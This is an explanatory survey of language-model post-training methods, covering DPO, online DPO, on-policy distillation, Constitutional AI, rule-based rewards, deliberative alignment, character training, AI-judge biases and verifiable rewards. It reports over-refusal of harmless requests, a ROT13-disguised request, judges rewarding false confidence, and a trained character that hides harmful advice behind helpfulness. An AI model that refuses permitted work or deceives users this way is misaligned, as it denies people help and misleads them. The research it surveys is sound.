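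In a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues, better preference data improved results more (8%) than using PPO instead of DPO did (2.5%), according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*.

The design of the reward can matter as much as the decision to use reinforcement learning. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. They used GSPO throughout but varied how the reward combined scores for correct notation, readability and faithfulness to the description. Equal weights worked best. Giving one score extra weight didn't improve the diagrams on that score, and sometimes made the model produce nearly the same poor diagram for every description.

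## Methods between imitation and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ in who writes the responses the model learns from and what signal comes with each one. Developers can make these choices separately, and several widely used methods combine them in ways that neither does. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* organises the field similarly, first by where the text comes from and then by the kind of signal.

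| Method | Who writes the responses | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | People or another model | Copy this response |
| Rejection sampling | The model, before the update | Copy the best of these responses |
| DPO | Usually an earlier version or other models | Prefer this response to that one |
| Online DPO | The current model | Prefer this response to that one |
| Reinforcement learning | The current model | One score for the response |
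| On-policy distillation | The current model | A grade on every token |

### Copying the best of several attempts

In rejection sampling, the model writes n responses to each prompt, a reward model or a checking program scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the best one. The model learns from its own text, as in reinforcement learning, but the update is the same as in supervised fine-tuning.

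How far this can move the model depends on n. For a given response, let u be the share of the model's other responses that it beats. For one random response, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Choosing the best of n multiplies the probability of a response by n × uⁿ⁻¹, which favours high values of u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the chosen responses. The average of ln u among them is −1/n, so:

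KL(best of n, original) ≈ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The approximation is good when each response is improbable and ties are rare. For n = 16, it gives a divergence of 1.84, and the chosen response beats 94% of the model's responses on average. Raising n to 256 increases the divergence to 4.55 and the percentage beaten to 99.6%, but requires 16 times as many samples.

Meta post-trained Llama 3 (2024) with rejection sampling and DPO instead of online reinforcement learning. Rejection sampling is simple and stable, but it discards all but one of the n responses to each prompt. If all n are bad, the model learns to copy a bad response unless the developer sets a minimum score.

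### Learning from pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on people's choices between two responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, π*(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where ρ is the reference model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

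r(y) = β × ln [ π*(y) / ρ(y) ] + β × ln Z

If a policy is optimal for some reward, its probabilities therefore reveal that reward, apart from the term with Z. Nobody can calculate Z in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

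gap = β × ln [ π(chosen) / ρ(chosen) ] − β × ln [ π(rejected) / ρ(rejected) ]

loss = −ln [ 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)) ]

This is the loss that trains a reward model in RLHF, with the language model's own probabilities supplying the scores.

Suppose the model has become 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response, and 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. The logarithms of these ratios are +2 and −1. Multiplying them by β = 0.1 gives 0.2 and −0.1, a gap of 0.3. The predicted chance that a rater picks the chosen response is then 57%, and the loss is 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start, when both ratios were 1. The next update raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, both with a strength of β × 0.43, where 0.43 is 1 minus the predicted chance. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect.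 Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. It trains on existing responses, which avoids slow sampling. In the original test on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO had a win rate of about 61%, compared with 57% for PPO (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the win rates varied with the wording of GPT-4's instructions.

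### How the preferred response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Log-ratios of −3 and −6 give the same loss, 0.55, as +2 and −1, but in the first case the preferred response is 20 times less likely than under the reference model. The lost probability goes to other responses, and the loss does not control which ones.

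Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that this can happen even with one prompt and one-word answers. They trained small models to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether they agreed with a statement. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

They trace the effect to how a model scores tokens, which it does by comparing its internal state with a list of numbers for each token. In a simplified version, each word has a single number for how negative it is, such as −1 for "Yes", +1 for "No" and +2 for "Never". To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the state by the difference between their numbers, 1 − 2 = −1. This changes the score of "No" by −1, that of "Never" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +1. Training therefore raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but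 also raises "Yes" relative to both.

For longer responses, the more similar the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses are, the more probability the preferred one tends to lose. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on one test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose responses had the most similar representations prevented this drop, and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses. A fall in the preferred response's probability can be harmless if the probability moves to responses that are just as good.

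*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred responses lost probability on test prompts too, and suggested that the way developers build their datasets is a cause. In the popular UltraFeedback dataset, for example, several language models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 chooses among their answers, so the two responses in a pair are often similar.

Reinforcement learning is less exposed to this problem, because a bad response that becomes more likely will soon be sampled and get a low score. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) gives a small example in which a model's output must follow a strict format. DPO with a weak KL penalty damaged the format, while GRPO kept it in 100% of responses even without a KL penalty, because every malformed response scored −1.

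### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

Online DPO creates new preference pairs during training instead of relying on previously collected ones. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst form the pair used in the DPO loss. The updated model then writes the next set of responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) places online DPO between standard DPO and PPO in complexity because it needs a reward model but no value network.

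*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary DPO with PPO on five preference datasets, using the same data and the same 13-billion-parameter starting model for both methods. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It was 2.9 points better in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points worse in truthfulness. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on which of 14 datasets it was trained on.

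That comparison changed both the algorithm and the age of the responses. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by varying how often they updated the copy of the model that writes responses to the latest weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, scored by a checking program, and separately on users' requests, scored by a reward model. The table shows accuracy on the Math500 test and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests.

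| Method | Writer's weights updated | Mathematics | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Fresh responses clearly mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. They didn't have to be perfectly fresh, since updating the model that generated them only every 100 steps gave 58.9% in mathematics. It is less certain which of the two online methods is better. On another test of general requests, judged by GPT-4o, GRPO scored 54.3 and online DPO 50.4.

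In one exception, *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model for statistics and got better, more consistent results from DPO than from GRPO. Google's Gemini, a much stronger model, generated the preference pairs for DPO. This may have helped DPO, which can learn from responses that the model being trained would not have generated itself.

### Why it can help to learn a judge first

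Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why the online route should perform better when both routes start from the same human comparisons. The reward model learns about preferences only from those comparisons, and the policy's new responses add no human judgements. In information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two routes lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

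In practice, the online and offline routes gave different results. Swamy and colleagues compared them on the Reddit summarisation data with Pythia models, using the same starting model, DPO loss and settings for both, so that only the training pairs differed. The offline route used the human comparisons directly. The online route first trained a reward model on them, then had the policy write 25 summaries of each post and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. GPT-4o preferred the online route's summaries, and the gap in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 points when the amount of human data varied. Online training also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human data.

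Their explanation is that judging is often easier to learn than generating. In a maze, a few examples are enough to show that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but following one requires knowing the right turn at every point. A reward model can therefore learn a simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning searches only among policies that are best under a simple rule. DPO has to search among all policies. Its implied reward is a sum of the policy's token log-probabilities, so learning that reward is as hard as learning to generate.

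Some of their results suggest that judging summaries is easy. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of many summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. Given the same starting model and data, an ordinary reward model also predicted held-out preferences more accurately than one that had to add up token scores, as DPO does.

If the explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When the task was to write two-word summaries, online training improved on offline DPO by only about one point. In the second test, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Judging by this measure requires knowing the reference summary, and a model that knows it can write it out. Online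 training brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO still helped slightly, so the model had not reached its limit.

The same experiments count against several rival explanations:

- **Staying close to the reference model.** Some researchers argue that offline methods do this less well. But both routes used the same form of regularisation, and the gap remained.
- **Easier optimisation.** Extra samples might make a good policy easier to find. But nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate.
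- **More varied data.** Reward models might make better use of it. But online training still improved the offline DPO model when all the human-style comparisons used summaries from a single model.
- **Better generalisation.** Reward models did rank unfamiliar responses better, but this doesn't explain why they should, given the same starting model and data.

Another explanation is that feedback is more useful on responses the model currently writes. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) argues that DPO uses true preference labels but only on fixed pairs, so doing better on those pairs may not improve the model's own responses. RLHF trains on current responses, but depends on how well the reward model generalises to them. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on new responses only extrapolate from the old comparisons.

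Their experiments best support their own account, but cover only one summarisation task, and two-word summaries may leave less room for any method to improve. The account is also not needed to explain all of the gap that Lanchantin and colleagues found. Their offline and online runs used the same ready-made reward model, but the online runs kept getting new information from its scores for new responses.

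### A grade on every token

On-policy distillation also trains the model on its own responses, but a teacher model scores every token. The model being trained is called the student, and the teacher is usually larger or better trained.

In each step, the student writes a response. The teacher then processes that text in a single pass, without writing anything itself, to find the probability it would have given each token. *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives the advantage of each token as:

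advantage = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

Finally, the program uses these advantages in a policy gradient update. Suppose the student writes "So 17 × 23 = 381", where the correct answer is 391, and each digit is a token.

| Token the student wrote | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
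| 8 | 0.60 | 0.01 | −4.09 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning with one score for the whole answer would penalise all of these tokens equally. Here almost all of the penalty falls on the wrong digit. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, gives a real example in which the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and failed to account for melting. The teacher's grades penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it.

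On average, these updates reduce KL(student, teacher), the same direction of KL divergence that penalised reinforcement learning uses. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a program for penalised reinforcement learning can be adapted by changing one line, replacing the reference model with the teacher. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes more exact versions that compare the two models' probabilities for many possible tokens, but the most widely used version compares only their probabilities for the token the student wrote.

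Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's text also gives a signal for every token, but only in situations the teacher reaches. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who plays from positions a beginner rarely reaches. In the same analogy, reinforcement learning is playing games and being told only who won, and on-policy distillation is playing games while a coach grades each move.

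The method requires access to the teacher's token probabilities. It also can't reinforce a good token that the student never generates, so when the student lacks the necessary knowledge, Thinking Machines Lab first fine-tunes it on text generated by the teacher. Because the student is trained to match the teacher's behaviour, the grades alone do little to make it better than the teacher.

### What on-policy distillation costs and achieves

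In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team reported a direct comparison, which Thinking Machines Lab reproduces. Both methods started from a student already fine-tuned on teacher-written text, and both were tested on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher text | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
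| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 60% on AIME'24 after fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 more prompts. The company estimated that further supervised fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million prompts in total to reach that score. By this estimate, distillation reduced the computing needed by a factor of 9 if the teacher model's text already existed, and by a factor of about 30 if the teacher model had to generate it. The company extrapolated the supervised figure from smaller runs, so the savings are approximate.

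In another test, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach the original version. The student caught up with its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, using 50 to 100 times less compute. Reinforcement learning was still needed to produce the teacher, so distillation doesn't replace it. The lab suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, and that distillation is a faster way to learn the strategy once it has been found.

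The method can also restore behaviour lost during fine-tuning. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mix of company documents and chat data, the model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the score on company questions to 41%.

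By 2026, developers were using on-policy distillation to train large models. NVIDIA, for example, trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from a teacher to reason more briefly. It received no reward for solving the task, but it maintained its performance.

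A more careful comparison found less benefit from having the student write the responses. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained students of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, separately varying who wrote the responses, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. For the Llama students, the best average accuracy on three reasoning tasks was 72% with student-written responses and 73% with teacher-written ones. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. With KL(teacher, student), as in supervised fine-tuning, accuracy was 71% to 73% regardless of who wrote the responses. With KL(student, teacher), it ranged from 35% to 72%, and the student did better when trained on its own responses.

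The gradients explain this sensitivity. Suppose there are two possible tokens. The teacher gives each a probability of 0.5, but the student gives the first only 0.001. Minimising KL(teacher, student) pushes the first token's logit up by 0.499. Minimising KL(student, teacher) pushes it up by only 0.007, because the update is multiplied by the student's low probability for that token.

Student-written text did help on arithmetic puzzles harder than those in training, where accuracy was 10% to 15% higher. But this advantage didn't reliably last. After further training with reinforcement learning, the best models were ones that had first learned from teacher-written text, even though they had solved almost none of the harder puzzles beforehand. Student-written text may also matter more for long answers, in which small errors can build up. Responses in the three main tasks averaged only 94 to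 135 tokens. In a test with mathematics solutions averaging 622 tokens, on-policy distillation with KL(student, teacher) gave the best result, though Piskorz and colleagues ran each version only once.

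## Training manners and refusals with AI judges and written rules

Human comparisons are expensive to collect, and they show which response a rater preferred but not why. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model judges the responses, guided by standards the developer has written. Much of the early work concerned refusals, where the rules are detailed, change often and cover tone as well as substance.

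### Why developers replaced many human ratings

Raters fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how some OpenAI raters, when ranking responses to users who mentioned self-harm, preferred those with the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Fixing such a problem often requires new labels, and a change of policy can too. Human data can also be unbalanced. One OpenAI model refused every harmless request in an evaluation because its training comparisons had too few cases where raters ranked a needless refusal low.

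Labels also reveal little about a developer's aims. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, point out that even if a developer published tens of thousands of labels, nobody could summarise their combined effect. At Anthropic, they replaced human labels for harmlessness with 16 short principles, called a constitution. Under one principle, the better response is the one more typical of "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person". They also wanted to stop the assistant giving evasive stock replies, as Anthropic's earlier one often did.

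### The two phases of Constitutional AI

The supervised phase started with a model trained only to be helpful. The researchers gave it about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful responses. The model answered each prompt, criticised its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, then repeated the critique and revision three more times. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it first recommended going at a busy time and taking small items. Its first revision advised against stealing and suggested food banks.

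The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful responses. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, and later ones changed little. The critiques were often inaccurate. In the grocery example, the model's fourth critique was that discussing the law might be too intense for young children, although the conversation hadn't mentioned children. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well.

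In the reinforcement learning phase, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt, and another model judged which was better according to one of the principles. If this judge gave the first response a 0.8 probability of being better, the reward model's training target was 0.8 instead of 1, which preserved the judge's uncertainty. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The rest of the process was the same as in RLHF.

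Crowdworkers compared the resulting models with two RLHF models, one trained for helpfulness alone and one for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Evasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised phase only | Better than RLHF for helpfulness alone, worse than RLHF for both | Worse than either RLHF model | Revisions were rarely evasive |
| Both phases | Better than either RLHF model or the supervised phase | No great loss | Almost never evasive |

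Supervised fine-tuning gave the model a safer starting point, and reinforcement learning then made it much more harmless. But the second phase also used human comparisons and nearly a million extra prompts, so the algorithm may not account for all of the improvement. The test also favoured Constitutional AI over RLHF. Crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, whereas the RLHF model had learned from older ratings that rewarded evasion.

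After too much reinforcement learning, the model became harsh with users who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

### Checklists as rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm. Mu and colleagues instead broke OpenAI's policy into true-or-false statements, such as "the response contains a short apology". They had found that language models judge single statements more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. The judge gives the probability that each statement is true, and the program computes a weighted sum of these probabilities.

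The rubric below scores three replies to the grocery question, using statements like theirs with invented weights and probabilities. The first reply is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The second is "I can't help with that. You should be ashamed of yourself." The third gives shoplifting tips.

| Statement | Weight | Polite refusal | Scolding refusal | Tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | +0.5 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
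| Clearly declines | +1.5 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Criticises the user | −1.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Gives some of the requested help | −3.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| **Rubric score** | | **1.82** | **0.45** | **−2.92** |
| Score from a helpfulness reward model | | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| **Total reward** | | **2.12** | **0.65** | **−0.92** |

The polite refusal's rubric score is 0.5 × 0.98 + 1.5 × 0.96 − 1.0 × 0.05 − 3.0 × 0.02 = 1.82. The helpfulness model alone would have ranked the tips higher, but with the rubric the refusal ranks higher.

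Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to synthetic responses whose correct ranking followed from the policy. For each pair, the loss is zero if the better response's total reward is at least 1 higher than the worse one's. Otherwise, the loss is the amount by which the gap falls short of 1. If the penalty for criticising the user were only −0.3, the polite refusal would score 0.84 higher than the scolding one, so the loss would be 0.16 and fitting would make the penalty stronger. With about 20 weights per type of response, fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop.

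The researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand and used them to refine the judge's instructions. They then compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size. Members of the team rated the responses without knowing which model had produced them.

| Safety training | Responses with no disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
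| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on human ratings was the safest, but it refused 15% of harmless requests. The model trained with rule-based rewards was slightly less safe but avoided most of those refusals.

Mu and colleagues also tested the two training stages separately on a smaller model. Fine-tuning it on ideal responses, then running reinforcement learning without the rules, made it moderately safer. Using the rules only in reinforcement learning improved safety more but caused more needless refusals. In this case, fine-tuning on the ideal responses helped the model recognise when to answer.

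From 2025, researchers extended the idea to rubrics written for individual prompts. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan and colleagues had a model turn each instruction into a checklist. AI judges and small programs scored responses against the checklist, and the researchers used the scores to make preference pairs for DPO. Even a short rubric can help a judge that already has the full policy. When OpenAI evaluated how well models follow its policy, it found that adding a sentence or two on what counts as compliance, such as "outputs only a single haiku", made grading more accurate.

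### Teaching the policy itself

In RLHF and Constitutional AI, the written rules shape the labels, but the model in training never sees the rules and has to infer them from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the text of the rules directly to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

Developers first put the relevant part of the safety policy in the prompt and have a reasoning model write its reasoning and a response. A judge that has the policy filters out poor results. Developers then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so it learns to recall the rules and reason about them unaided. During reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the policy scores new responses, which trains the model to use its reasoning more effectively. In one of OpenAI's examples,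 a user disguised a request for untraceable payment methods by shifting every letter 13 places in the alphabet. The o1 model decoded it, recalled the rule against helping people evade the police and refused.

In its paper on the method, OpenAI tested each stage alone. Models with safety training in only one stage did better than models with none, but worse than models with both.

Memorising rules may also make a model rigid. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) argues that training on reasoning that cites explicit rules teaches a model to associate recalling a rule with refusing. It proposes letting the model decide when to look up the rules, as it does with other tools. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments on open models that reasoning from example cases generalised better than reasoning from long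 lists of rules.

OpenAI revised its own approach for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show why. Its o3 model gave full technical details for igniting a firework compound when a request sounded neutral, but refused a blunter request for the same information. It was judging the user's apparent intent more than the danger of its own answer. The new training judges the response instead:

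reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose detailed instructions for something dangerous score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a courteous refusal with safe alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to decline and offer something useful.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with each approach, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The new approach was safer on requests with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest. On malicious requests, its safe responses scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with concrete, appropriate alternatives 3, so it measures much the same behaviour that the training rewarded. The models' training also differed in both stages, so the comparison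 doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward.

### Character training

Character training aims to give a model consistent traits, such as warmth or curiosity, that affect everything it writes, including the tone of its refusals. AI companies have disclosed few details of their methods, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a complete recipe and tested it on three small open models.

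"Open Character Training" used a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters. The humorous character's constitution says the character isn't afraid to tease gently, as long as it stays respectful. A larger model answered prompts with the constitution in its context, and the smaller model being trained answered the same prompts without it. DPO then trained the smaller model to prefer the larger model's responses to its own.

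Next, the trained model generated 10,000 responses to prompts about itself, such as a request for a biography covering its beliefs and values, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on this text strengthened the character and added details that the constitution had left out. The recipe uses no online reinforcement learning.

The original Llama 3.1 8B and its caring and sarcastic versions all declined to say where to buy steroids. The original replied "I can't help with that," the caring version gently suggested healthier approaches, and the sarcastic version joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and pointed to legal supplements.

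A model's description of its own personality is a poor guide to how it behaves, so Maiya and colleagues measured character indirectly. They told each model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, and had a judge identify the trait from the response. Over 25,000 trials, this ranked about 150 traits by how often the model chose them. Training raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87, so it had moved different models towards the same character. The trained characters also withstood attempts to break them better than characters set by a prompt, with little or no loss on standard tests of ability. But the method worked for bad characters too, including one that hides harmful advice behind apparent helpfulness.

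### Faults of AI judges

Accuracy depends heavily on the judge's size. On the statements in OpenAI's checklists, Mu and colleagues measured 44% accuracy for their smallest judge, 68% and 75% for two larger ones, and 94% for the largest. Models trained with smaller judges were about as safe as those trained with larger ones but refused more harmless requests.

Judges can also favour longer answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues padded answers by repeating a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. To correct for this bias, Dubois and colleagues estimated in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) how much the difference in length affected the judge's choices, then calculated what the win rate would have been at equal length. Before the correction,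 one model's win rate ranged from 23% to 64% depending on whether it was told to be brief or wordy. The correction narrowed that range to between 42% and 52%.

The evidence that judges prefer their own style was weaker in that early work. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude about 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to settle the question. A developer can reduce the risk by using a judge from a different model family. Maiya and colleagues used the same model, GLM 4.5 Air, as both teacher and judge, but the judge's task was to identify a trait, which leaves less room for favouritism than choosing the better answer.

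Confident wording can also sway a judge. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), Lee and colleagues found that judges, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing uncertainty. Training on such judgements could teach a model to sound surer than it should.

AI judges can be overconfident. When Bai and colleagues had their judge reason before choosing between responses, the probabilities it assigned were usually near 0 or 1, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. Drawing on all 16 principles instead of one also made the reward model more robust.

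### Rules, values and reasons in 2026

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The company is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter as well as what they require. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI plans to share results later and acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

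The update also retires most of OpenAI's detailed style rules and lets style adapt to each person's preferences. Some stronger defaults remain. For example, a user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model shouldn't take a side just because it thinks the user would like to hear it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, argues that the spec still consists of rules for action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue. He objects to OpenAI treating "love humanity" and "be curious", which once had their own sections, as matters of style that it could cut. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If models learn better from cases than from long lists of rules, as Jin and colleagues found, the choice of examples could matter as much as the wording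 of the values.

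## Training on answers a computer can check

A program can check some answers without a judge. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, run tests on a piece of code, or inspect the end state of a task. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the result of this check as the reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With these values, the average reward for a prompt is the model's chance of passing.

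In the Tülu 3 recipe of 2024, RLVR was a small final stage with about 10,000 prompts. Lambert says it was meant to improve core skills such as mathematics while maintaining the model's overall performance. DeepSeek used RLVR on a much larger scale to train its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025.

### What the program checks and what it ignores

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. They also used bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. The model received a description of the bug, the faulty code and tests that the code failed, and had to make the tests pass.

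The same idea works for agents that act over many steps. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in simulated environments that reward the agent for completing its task. Its success rate rose from 13% to 92% on household chores and from 15% to 74% on crafting items in a game.

Correct answers and working code are a large part of helpfulness, and people often can't judge them at a glance. Length and confident wording can sway raters and AI judges, but they don't change whether an answer matches the solution. However, the check measures only correctness. If a user asks for 15% of 80, a reply of 12 gets a reward of 1 even if it insults the user, while a patient explanation that ends in 14 gets 0. There is no answer key for tact, tone or open questions such as whether to take a job. Guo and colleagues even left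 out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check automatically. For writing and similar tasks, they relied on supervised examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Before R1, Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning. They suspected that copying people's written solutions would limit what the model could discover, because such solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that led to them.

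The prompt was an instruction to reason first and then answer, with a pair of tags around each part. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted scores, one for correctness and one for using the tags. At each of the 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions and was then updated with GRPO.

Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The responses also grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had shown the model examples of this behaviour. Some of the late improvement came after the researchers doubled the maximum response length at 8,200 steps, when both accuracy and length jumped.

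In learning to reason, the model drew on its pretraining data, which contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say this exposure allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, the researchers collected R1-Zero's responses to thousands of problems and kept those that were correct and reasonably readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, first-person style. Another DeepSeek model rewrote more of them in the same style and translated mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question, and people checked the results. The researchers then fine-tuned the original base model on these examples and ran reinforcement learning again.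 These were the first steps of the longer process that produced R1.

| Test | R1-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | Base model fine-tuned on the rewritten examples | The same model after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
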